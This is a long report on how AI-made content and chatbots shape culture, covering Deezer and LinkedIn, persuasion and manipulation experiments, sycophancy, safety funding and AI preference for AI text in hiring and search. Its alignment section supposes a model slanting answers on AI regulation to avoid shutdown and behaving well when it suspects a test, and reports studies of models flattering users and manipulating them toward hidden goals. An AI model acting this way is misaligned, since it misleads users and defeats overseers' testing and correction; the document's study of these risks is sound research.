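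The case shows why uploads are a poor measure of culture. More than half of the tracks uploaded to Deezer on peak days are AI-made, but hardly anyone chooses to listen to them. We can't say how much Deezer's rules contribute to this low listening. Most listening on any service goes to artists people already know, and a new track by an unknown human would usually get very few plays too. Deezer also began detecting AI tracks and excluding them from recommendations in the same year, so there is no long record of how listeners responded to them before the exclusion. Deezer could find out by letting a random sample of AI tracks into recommendations for a month and counting how often people skipped or saved them.

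More than 53,000 people joined Deezer from competing services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But someone with one AI-generated track in a library of hundreds may rarely listen to AI music, and people who switch services may not be typical of streaming users.

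The 57% figure is also very sensitive to detection errors. If a listener has 500 songs, all made by people, and the detector wrongly flags one human song in 1,000, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the chance is about 5%. Nearly all the figures in this case come from Deezer, which has been selling its detector to other companies since January 2026, so an independent test of the error rate would be valuable.

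### LinkedIn, where AI posts were welcome

Until recently, LinkedIn took nearly the opposite approach. For years it built AI writing tools into the site. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, collected about a million posts that users of its browser extension saw on five sites over two months. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that about 40% of the LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words were entirely AI-written, compared with about 10% on Reddit and Substack. According to PPC Land (2026), LinkedIn supplied a third of the items Pangram scanned but 62% of those it flagged.

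These figures describe what people see, unlike upload counts. Pangram's chief executive thinks they are too low, because people who install an AI detector probably avoid AI posts more than most. But people might equally install a detector because their feeds are full of AI posts, which would make the figures too high.

Much of the contrast with Deezer comes from the kind of content. A LinkedIn post carries the name of a colleague or former classmate, and people will read what someone they know has posted, even if AI wrote it. An AI song on Deezer usually starts with no audience. It also competes with 70 years of popular songs, while a LinkedIn post competes mostly with other new posts. So the two cases don't show what would happen if LinkedIn copied Deezer's rules.

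LinkedIn's own change of course is better evidence. In July 2026 it added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop", and people clicked it more than a million times in two weeks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that views of posts the company classed as slop were 40% lower than a few weeks earlier. LinkedIn also said it would replace its feature for rewriting users' posts with one that only proofreads them.

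The 40% figure comes from the company, and some of it could reflect users learning to write posts that the classifier misses. But it measures attention, and it changed within weeks. If it is roughly right, a platform that shows people less AI content can do more in a month than European quotas have been shown to do in years. LinkedIn also had a commercial reason to act, because it sells access to real professionals and loses value if users suspect they aren't dealing with real people.

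### Errors, evasion and mixed work

Every rule that treats AI content differently needs a way to recognize it. Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026), but a company can only measure this on tracks it already knows are AI-made. It counts the tracks it misses as human music. Deezer's detector recognizes the output of popular generators such as Suno and Udio, and the company says it is getting better at spotting generators it hasn't seen before, but people who profit from fraud have a strong incentive to look for new ones.

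Detectors can also mistake human music for AI music. If 90,000 human tracks are uploaded in a day, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would shut 90 of them out of recommendations. Over a year, that is about 33,000 songs, many by unknown musicians who depend on recommendations to find listeners. Pangram estimates that its text detector has a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, and a music detector that matched this would make 90% fewer of these mistakes. A fair system would still need a quick way for artists to appeal.

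Marks added by generators should cause fewer false alarms, but they are easy to lose. Metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot or copies a paragraph into a new document, and people running their own copy of an open model can leave it out. Labeling laws will probably work best on careless or honest users, which is still somewhat useful if most AI content comes from people who don't mean to deceive.

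Work made partly by people and partly by AI is a harder problem, because better detection doesn't solve it. A songwriter might write the lyrics and have AI sing them. Deezer labels only fully AI-made tracks, though most people in its survey wanted labels on AI-assisted music too. LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day but accepts that many people refine their thoughts with AI (Fortune, 2026). Article 50 lets a newspaper publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor checks it and takes responsibility.

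Each of these limits is sensible, because if everything AI had touched needed a label, nearly everything would soon have one. But they leave shared model bias largely unaddressed. If a million people write their own first drafts and accept the same model's suggestions, the results may sound alike even though none of them needs a label.

### Who decides what counts as balance?

The more directly a rule controls people's attention, the more power it gives to whoever applies it. A label raises fairly mild concerns about free speech because it adds information and leaves the choice to the reader. A rule about which opinions a feed must show is much more dangerous, because the government that writes it has an incentive to favor opinions that help it win the next election.

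In February 2024, France's highest administrative court ruled that the media regulator, Arcom, must consider everyone who appears on a channel when it checks whether the channel presents a range of views. Arcom now looks for clear and lasting imbalance in subjects, speakers and viewpoints. This is about as close as existing law comes to the standard one might want for a chatbot that answers political questions. Complaints to Arcom rose from 31,870 in 2023 to 112,854 in 2024, partly because of new ways to file them online, and about eight and a half full-time staff handle them. Arcom accepts that some complaints come from organized political campaigns but believes its procedures prevent them from succeeding. The senator who reviewed Arcom's work expected the new standard to bring still more complaints and little benefit to viewers, who can already choose among many channels.

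Governments and platforms can avoid much of this trouble with AI-made content by letting the audience choose. Deezer plans to let users filter fully AI-generated music out of their search results before the end of 2026, so nobody has to decide for all listeners whether such music deserves to be heard. The share of users who turn the filter on will also show how many of the 41% who say they want one care enough to use it. But few people change default settings, so a low share wouldn't mean that the rest are happy with AI music. Deezer could learn more by asking every new subscriber to choose when they sign up.

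## What can alignment teams do about AI systems that seek influence?

A filter can keep AI-made songs out of someone's search results, but it is much less useful when that person is talking to an AI. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics or their families. Stopping those chatbots from steering people is largely a job for alignment teams, which work to make AI systems pursue the aims that the people responsible for them intend.

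Goal-directed influence differs from the other drivers because it adapts. A model that compares time to a river will keep doing so whether or not anyone starts to think of time that way. A feed that ranks by clicks will promote an attack on either party, as long as people click. But a system whose aim is to make people oppose a new tax will drop an argument that isn't working and try another. Blocking one argument therefore achieves little. Alignment teams have to change the system's aim or give it fewer chances to act on that aim.

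### Where the push comes from

During training, a model may acquire an aim that nobody chose. Suppose a company trains a model on long tasks that it can finish only if nobody switches it off, and the model later slants its answers about AI regulation to make a shutdown less likely. The company may not find out.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, arises instead because developers train models partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of being told they are right. If someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, the model says yes. It also says yes if the sister asks whether she was right to stop speaking to them, so it isn't spreading a particular belief.

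An operator, the business or campaign that sets up a chatbot and writes its instructions, can also direct it to seek influence. If a campaign tells a model to win votes and it does, the model is well aligned with the campaign, though perhaps not with the voters. Since the model is working as intended, the remedy is a rule about what operators may ask for.

### When an operator says "persuade"

Most of the strong evidence concerns operators' instructions, because researchers can simply write the instruction themselves.

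*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI shifted them by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They then received eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them, and their score rose by one point, which may have been chance.

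The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, or nearly a third, which left it level with the coached debaters.

One simple option is for a company to limit the length of its chatbot's replies when an operator wants to persuade people. Customers wouldn't put up with a 90-second wait, though, and the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show what a length limit would do alone.

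Developers could also train their models to be accurate. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and both were about equally associated with changes of opinion, so an honest campaign would lose little persuasive power. Someone who changes their mind because of good evidence may well be better off, and that isn't drift. A chatbot can still mislead, though, by picking only the accurate claims that suit its side.

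Developers already affect persuasiveness through training, probably without meaning to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the best instructions increased it by 27%, but both made the models less accurate. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than one point, which is reassuring about the risk of personally tailored propaganda.

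But a campaign can also use a model that anyone can download, and no alignment team can stop people from making it more persuasive on their own computers. In the same experiments, a small downloadable model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies each time. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

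Tests of opinion can also miss effects on behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of their two experiments, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though they still added 16.2 points. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but won signatures mostly from people who did. Limiting the number of claims might therefore protect opinions but do little to stop a campaign from mobilizing its supporters.

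Labels look less promising here than they did for choosing between texts. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers haven't found that labeling a message as AI-made makes it less persuasive.

### Testing for manipulation

Developers need a way to tell harmful persuasion from the acceptable kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine for themselves. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for eight signs of manipulation, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency.

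Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to choose the riskier fund. They also told one version to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive anyone or invent information. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

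In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive, and both usually beat the cards. On supplements, the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

The number of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how many people change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues argue for measuring both, because trying to manipulate someone is wrong even if it fails. It is hard to set a single limit that a model must stay under before release, because a limit on tactics would miss a model that misleads people calmly and politely, and a limit on changed opinions would penalize one that explains things well. Results from one country also may not apply elsewhere,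 since participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Several developers now mention manipulation in the documents they publish alongside new models, and the results in Gemini 3's document came from an earlier version of this test. This sets a precedent for testing before release. But because the researchers gave the model its goal, the test doesn't show whether a model would try to influence people for reasons of its own.

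### Flattery

AI models can flatter users without being instructed to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Stanford University (2026) reports that when users described deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful behavior, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

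In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The paper's 2025 version reported a drop of 28% for people who considered a hypothetical exchange and 10% for those who chatted live. One possible reason is that the flattering model was less likely to suggest considering the other person's point of view.

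These experiments also test a remedy, because the comparison group used a model that didn't flatter. People who used that model were more willing to reconcile, or at least to say they would. But participants trusted the flattering model more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to want to use it again. A company that trains on users' approval will keep rewarding flattery, and one that stops may lose customers. This makes flattery hard to separate from ranking for engagement.

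Developers could change whose approval counts by asking raters to read a conflict from both sides before judging the advice, or by asking users a month later whether it helped. They could also count how often a model raises the other person's point of view, which is easy to measure. Chatbots will probably change everyday culture more through flattery than through secret aims, because flattery already appears in every model tested and bears on the common decision of whether to apologize.

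### Aims that nobody chose

There is much less evidence about aims that models acquire in training, at least for influence on culture. In all the persuasion experiments above, researchers told the model what to argue for.

The training-text experiment described earlier comes closest to measuring a remedy. Extra training text about well-behaved AI made misaligned answers much rarer, but nobody checked whether the models also became less likely to push an agenda on users.

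A more direct test would be to give a model no goal and have it discuss thousands of ordinary topics, including some in which it might have a stake, such as whether governments should restrict AI. A steady lean in its answers could just be a shared bias. It would be better evidence of an aim if the model also changed tactics when users disagreed and kept returning to the same conclusion. Testers would have to hide any sign that the conversations were a test, because a model with a hidden aim might behave well if it suspected one.

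### From one conversation to a culture

AI can produce a 13-point shift in a quarter of an hour, but most of it wears off within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a related experiment, AI increased donations to a children's charity but had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

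If 60% of the remaining change in opinion faded every month, only 1% would be left after five months. More than that survived, so perhaps most of a change fades quickly while a small part lasts. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and topics.

How much these conversations change culture depends on whether their lasting effects add up. If someone had one such conversation every month and each left a separate 1.9 points behind, a year of them would move that person by about 23 points. If they kept hearing the same arguments, the twelfth conversation might add nothing. And if half the conversations favored the other side, the person could end up roughly where they started. We can't tell from an experiment with a single conversation which of these would happen.

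Some studies follow people for longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short chats changed how people judged violations of moral norms for at least two weeks. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The researchers inferred that people hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them, but this evidence is indirect. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 770 Italian adults discussed one topic, such as climate change, with a chatbot in four weekly rounds. Repeated conversations are closer to how people use chatbots at home, but a month is still a short time for cultural change.

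Like most of the feed experiments, these studies measure only the participants, so they can't show whether people pass their new opinions on. Researchers could give several thousand volunteers assistants that differ slightly in behavior, such as how readily they flatter, and after a year survey both the volunteers and their partners and close friends. That would be slow and expensive, but it could detect a change spreading to people who had never used the assistants.

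### How many people work on this?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on related policy, research and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These are informed guesses based on staff pages and published work. One reader suggested that the actual number of technical workers might be 1.5 to 2 times as high, because earlier estimates had all been too low.

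Funding is growing faster. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, although some of this money is counted twice because it passes through two funders. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

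Much less goes to persuasion, manipulation or effects on society. None of the bulletin's profiles of the six largest funders lists persuasion or cultural change as a priority, though the OpenAI Foundation lists AI's effects on young people and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic gives some money to "reason & democracy". The five main papers on persuasion, manipulation and flattery discussed here have 30 different authors, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind or Stanford. Perhaps one or two hundred people worldwide do this research, though that is a guess. Some are psychologists or political scientists whom a count of AI safety organizations would miss.

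Even fewer people work on gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours lists four organizations where people might work on it: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS, which led the original paper), Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving. In the 2025 headcount, ACS had five people, Forethought eight and Rethink Priorities five. Formation Research, which studies how a society might get stuck in a bad state, had two. That makes 20 people, less than 2% of the field, and not all of them work on this problem. A few others contribute, including researchers at the universities of Toronto and Montreal who co-wrote the paper. Work on gradual disempowerment also has to cover the economy and the state, not only culture.

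Goal-directed influence is therefore only partly neglected. Preventing models from acquiring bad aims is one of the main purposes of a field with over a thousand people, but almost nobody works on finding out how persuasive or flattering chatbots affect a society over ten years.

### Would alignment be enough?

Some people think this imbalance is fine because, as 80,000 Hours describes the view, advanced AI systems will help us deal with gradual disempowerment if we avoid the other dangers from AI. An AI that was capable and on our side could notice that culture was moving in a direction people would regret, explain why, and help them design better institutions. If so, it makes sense to put most researchers on alignment now and leave slow cultural problems until we have much better help.

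Kulveit and colleagues reply that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for the rest of the problem. They apply "alignment" to societies as well as machines, using it to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. A society can be poorly aligned in this sense even if every machine in it does what its designers intend.

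Suppose a city is voting on a new tram line, and supporters and opponents both use chatbots to argue their case in thousands of private conversations. Every chatbot does what its operator intended, yet the result may depend on which side could afford more conversations. The voters didn't want that, and perhaps the campaigns didn't either, but a campaign that held back would lose.

Someone who trusts aligned AI to fix this could answer that each voter will also have an assistant and can ask it to check the claims. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests. They propose tracking how much influence humans and AI have over culture, requiring human oversight of some decisions, taxing revenue from AI, and studying "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and machines working for people. The two sides agree on some of the tools but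 disagree about whether people will get and use them without a deliberate effort.

Research on flattery gives some reason to doubt that better alignment would help. People who had just received worse advice about a conflict trusted the adviser more and were more eager to return. Better alignment could make flattery worse if "aligned" means giving users what they like at the time. Assistants that give users what they would still be glad of a year later could help a great deal, but they would have to compete for customers with assistants that are more fun to talk to. Alignment teams can build these better assistants and measure whether they work, but can't make people choose them. Someone working on that problem would need to know more about advertising, defaults and consumer law than about training language models.

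## Do AI curators prefer AI-made content?

Even people who never talk to a chatbot for fun may let one choose a kettle, find a scientific paper or shortlist job candidates. The chatbot usually starts from written descriptions, many of which AI now writes. If it tends to favor AI-written text, human writers will have a good reason to write more like AI.

### Kettles, papers and films

*AI–AI bias* is a language model's tendency to choose model-written text over human-written text more often than human judges do. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *AI–AI bias* with 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item already had a human-written description (the shop's sales text, the paper's abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary). Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) each wrote another. The same models then received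 a human description and an AI description of the same item, once in each order, and had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy.

The researchers tried to make the descriptions differ in style but not in content. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the shop's text to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For the papers, the models read everything except the abstract and had to keep to roughly its length, because they otherwise wrote two or three times as much. The films are a weaker test because the models received only a title and a year and wrote the plot from memory, so their summaries could differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

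People in the study also chose between the same descriptions, without being told which ones AI had written. The table shows how often people and models chose the AI version.

| Item | AI writer | People | Models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
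| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

We need to compare the models' choices with people's because a model might pick AI text for being better. People picked GPT-4's abstracts over scientists' 61% of the time and the models did so 78% of the time, so only the 17-point difference counts as AI–AI bias. With products, people mostly preferred the shop's text, while the models mostly preferred the AI text. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no bias.

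The baseline is rough, though, because it comes from 13 research assistants, with six judging each kind of item. If one of the six chose AI text 30 percentage points more often than the others, the average would rise by five points. That is nearly half the gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts, but only a small part of the gap for products.

### Better writing, or just AI writing?

The journal that published the experiment also printed a critical letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025). Yu suggested that human text, especially by amateurs, may be less polished than AI text, so part of the bias could be a correct judgment of quality. Yu also doubted that the models were favoring other AI systems as such. The descriptions didn't name their authors, so the models may only have been responding to certain features of style.

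Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, replied that online shops often hire professionals to write their descriptions and that scientists put a lot of work into abstracts. In any case, if AI text were noticeably better to people, they would choose it more often too, and the test counts only how much more often AIs choose it than people do. A well-written description is also not evidence that the product is good. Kulveit and colleagues accepted that style may be the cause, but argued that this harms human writers just as much.

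The reply is convincing about quality, to the extent that a few research assistants can stand in for shoppers and scientists. But whether models respond to style or to authorship matters more for culture than the reply suggests. If models could detect and reward AI authorship itself, people could do nothing about it, but they can copy a style that models reward. Human writing would then survive but sound more and more like AI writing.

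Both descriptions in each pair also belonged to the same item, so no choice could leave the buyer with a worse product. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large a disadvantage would outweigh a model's preference for AI-written descriptions. Researchers could measure this by raising the price of the item with the AI-written description until the model chose the other one. A bias that disappears at a price difference of 50 cents would worry shopkeepers much less than one that persists at $20.

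### Do models prefer their own writing?

A model that chooses AI text might favor AI text in general or only its own. *Own-model preference* is a model's extra preference for its own output, beyond any general preference for AI text. A preference shared by all models is the bigger threat to variety, because a single description written to suit them would work everywhere and everyone would have a reason to use it. If every model favored only its own text, a seller would need a different description for each chatbot, and the chatbots would pull human writing in several directions at once.

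Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the data from Laurito and colleagues' experiment to separate the two. The 21,828 valid choices fill three tables, one for each kind of item, with five writers down the side and the same five models as choosers along the top. Żatuchin modeled each cell as

share choosing AI text = average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + own-model effect + noise

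where the own-model effect applies only if the writer and the chooser are the same model. In a complete table, it equals the average of the five cells in which models judged their own text minus the average of the other 20. For products, that is 78.8% − 77.5%, or 1.3 points. It was −1.0 points for abstracts, 5.4 for films and 1.9 overall.

Żatuchin tested whether chance could explain this by changing which chooser counted as each writer's "self". Of the 120 ways to match the five writers with the five choosers, 17 (14%) gave an effect at least as large as the observed one, so the data provide no good evidence that these models prefer their own writing. An effect of five points would almost certainly have shown up, but the data can't rule out one of two or three.

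The models' shared preference is far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which creates a commercial interest in whether they share one taste, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

The reanalysis also found that some models usually chose whichever text came first, and others usually chose the second. In the runs that recorded the order of the texts, it determined the choice for between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Leaving out those items changed the share of choices that went to AI text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42.

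Showing every pair in both orders stops this habit from favoring either source, but the habit can still hide a preference. Suppose a model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of its content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. The AI text comes first half the time, so the model chooses it in 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of cases, which makes a strong preference look weak. A real shopping assistant may read its list in only one order, and for some models that order could matter more to a seller than who wrote the description.

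Other research suggests that some models favor their own output in some tasks, but not as a general rule. According to Żatuchin's review, Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges of equally good answers and found that eight favored their own while nine marked their own down. Two other teams found that models favored others from the same family by between 3 and 12 points. Chen, Wei and colleagues studied tasks with checkable answers and found that when strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct.

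### Who gets the interview?

A preference for AI prose harms people more when they are describing themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models became common. They deleted the summary at the top of each résumé and had nine language models each write a new one from the rest of the text. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the stronger one.

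Xu and colleagues measured bias as

bias = share choosing its own summary − share choosing the human summary

A model that picks its own summary 91 times out of 100 therefore scores 91 − 9 = 82 points. GPT-4o scored 82 even after a statistical adjustment for features such as length, vocabulary and tone. The other four large open or commercial models in the paper's top group scored at least 67. Small models showed much less bias. Mistral-7B scored 28, a small Llama model scored about 12, and the smallest model showed no clear bias.

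Measurable features don't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 still tended to choose their own summaries when people thought the human-written one was better. Only three people judged each pair, though, and each person judged 30 pairs. In a separate check, when the models polished the original summaries instead of writing new ones, the bias was generally smaller but didn't go away. This matters because many applicants use AI this way.

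Despite the paper's title, the results look more like a preference shared across models than a preference by each model for its own output. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries by 12 to 16 points after the statistical adjustment. But when quality was measured by human judgments, none of the three models tested showed a significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

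Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten résumés for interview. The ten résumés came from five people, each appearing once with their own summary and once with a summary written by that model. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. Depending on the occupation, résumés with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

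If those percentages are ratios, the AI versions took between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four places instead of two. Xu and colleagues use similar wording elsewhere for differences in percentage points, and if they mean that here, the advantage is larger. The simulation probably exaggerates how much the summary matters, because every candidate appeared twice, so work experience and qualifications varied less than they do among real applicants.

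The advantage would also shrink as more people used AI. There are only four places, so an applicant with an AI-written summary gains at someone else's expense. If all the applicants had one, nobody would gain, and the employer would receive ten summaries that sounded alike.

### A search engine's top five

Before a chatbot can choose between two pages, a search system has to find them. Many modern search systems, called dense retrievers, rank passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. Embeddings are the same kind of number lists that researchers used to compare chatbots' answers. *Source bias* is a search system's tendency to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning.

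Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, measured it with a score called ΔNDSR@5, which compares how much of the top five each source occupies. Higher places count for more, because people are more likely to read them. The passage at rank *i* has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*), and

ΔNDSR@5 = (total weight of human passages − total weight of AI passages) ÷ total weight of all five

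A score of 1 means that people wrote all five passages, −1 means that AI wrote them all, and 0 means an even split. Suppose a search returns this ranking:

| Rank | Writer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 1.00 |
| 2 | AI | 0.63 |
| 3 | Human | 0.50 |
| 4 | AI | 0.43 |
| 5 | Human | 0.39 |

The human passages have a total weight of 0.89, the AI passages 2.06 and all five 2.95. The score is (0.89 − 2.06) ÷ 2.95, or about −0.40. Counting passages without weights would give (2 − 3) ÷ 5 = −0.20. The weighted score is lower because AI passages are in the top two ranks. If the human passages were in those ranks instead, the score would be about +0.11, even with three AI passages among the five.

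Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections in which human passages had AI-written counterparts with the same meaning. Five of the retrievers had learned from *relevance labels*, records of which passages answer which questions. These five favored AI text on all 14 collections, and in 61 of the 70 combinations the bias was larger than chance would readily explain. The average score was about −0.10, meaning AI passages held 55% of the weight in the top five results and human passages 45%. The bias was consistent but fairly small, and much weaker than in the ranking above.

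The other eight retrievers showed no common pattern. One, BCE, favored human text in most collections, in one case with a score of +0.64. Search systems therefore don't have to prefer AI text, and a website's chance of appearing near the top may depend on which retriever a company uses.

The AI passages were often shorter than the human ones, which could have given them an unfair advantage. But when Huang and colleagues lengthened the AI passages without changing their meaning, the retrievers trained on relevance labels still preferred them.

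### How search systems learn the preference

Two studies from 2026 trace source bias to this training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) followed several retrievers through successive training stages. The clearest case is Contriever, which first learned from ordinary unlabeled text and was then fine-tuned by its developers on MS MARCO, a large and widely used collection of questions with labeled answers.

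Xion and Nejdl tested both versions on questions whose correct answer appeared in a human passage and in an AI rewrite of it. The table shows roughly how often each kind of correct passage came first.

| Question set | Contriever | Human passage first | AI passage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| SciFact | After MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| NQ320K | Before MS MARCO | 23.5% | 19.6% |
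| NQ320K | After MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |

After fine-tuning, Contriever switched from favoring human passages to favoring AI passages on both question sets. Xion and Nejdl measure this preference with Relative Δ, the gap between the human and AI scores as a percentage of their average. (The formula printed in their paper divides by the sum, but their figures match the average.) Contriever went from +19.9 to −25.5 on SciFact and from +17.7 to −22.6 on NQ320K. The scores for human passages in NQ320K rose slightly after fine-tuning, but the scores for AI passages rose much more.

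Contriever's preference didn't switch from human to AI text in every test. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it themselves and tested it on MS MARCO's own passages, its ΔNDSR@5 fell from +0.280 to +0.012, still a very slight preference for human text. Its preference shifted toward AI text on 11 of their 14 collections. On HotpotQA, one of the other three, it started with a strong preference for AI text (−0.273) and ended near zero.

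The other retrievers behaved similarly. Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers on two question sets, and after training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results favored AI text, regardless of the retriever's earlier preference. But three of the eight had moved toward human text, because those retrievers had strongly favored AI text before training. The preference was stronger after training in four of the eight cases and weaker in the other four.

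Other training data can have the opposite effect. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written NQ320K passages instead, it ranked the correct human passage first 41.7% of the time and the AI one first 14.6% of the time. When they trained it on AI rewrites of the same passages, the human passage came first 22.1% of the time and the AI one 36.7%. The feedback loop through training data can therefore affect search systems as well as chatbots.

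Learning from MS MARCO's answers makes a system favor AI text, even though those answers predate ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The passages labeled as correct answers tend to differ from the rest in ways that have little to do with the question, such as being more fluent and using slightly more specific words. AI text differs from human text in the same ways, so a retriever that learns to treat fluency as a sign of a correct answer will score AI text higher.

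An experiment supports this. Retrievers learn by comparing a correct passage with incorrect ones, some of which usually come from the general collection. Huang and colleagues trained one retriever using only correct answers to other questions as the incorrect passages, so fluency no longer distinguished correct passages from incorrect ones. Its average score was −0.023, compared with −0.097 for a retriever trained in the usual way. But these incorrect passages were also easier to reject, so fluency may not account for the whole difference.

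### Does predictable wording explain it?

The two studies differ on how much of the bias comes from predictable wording. Researchers measure predictability by *perplexity*, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. If the model gives each word a chance of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. AI text usually has low perplexity because models write by choosing likely words. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that retrievers prefer AI text because of its low perplexity.

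Xion and Nejdl tested whether predictable wording caused the bias by attaching a word-predicting component to each retriever, to measure how predictable a text was to the retriever itself. If predictable wording was the cause, the retriever should usually have given the more predictable passage in each matched pair the higher score. With Contriever on SciFact, this happened only 42.2% of the time before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after it, both slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

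Huang and colleagues found a tiny link between how predictable a passage is and how highly it scores. They measured predictability with a separate language model and compared it with the scores of 57.6 million question–passage pairs. More predictable passages, which have lower perplexity, scored slightly higher, with correlations between perplexity and score of −0.021 to −0.033. Predictability therefore accounts for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores (0.033² ≈ 0.001).

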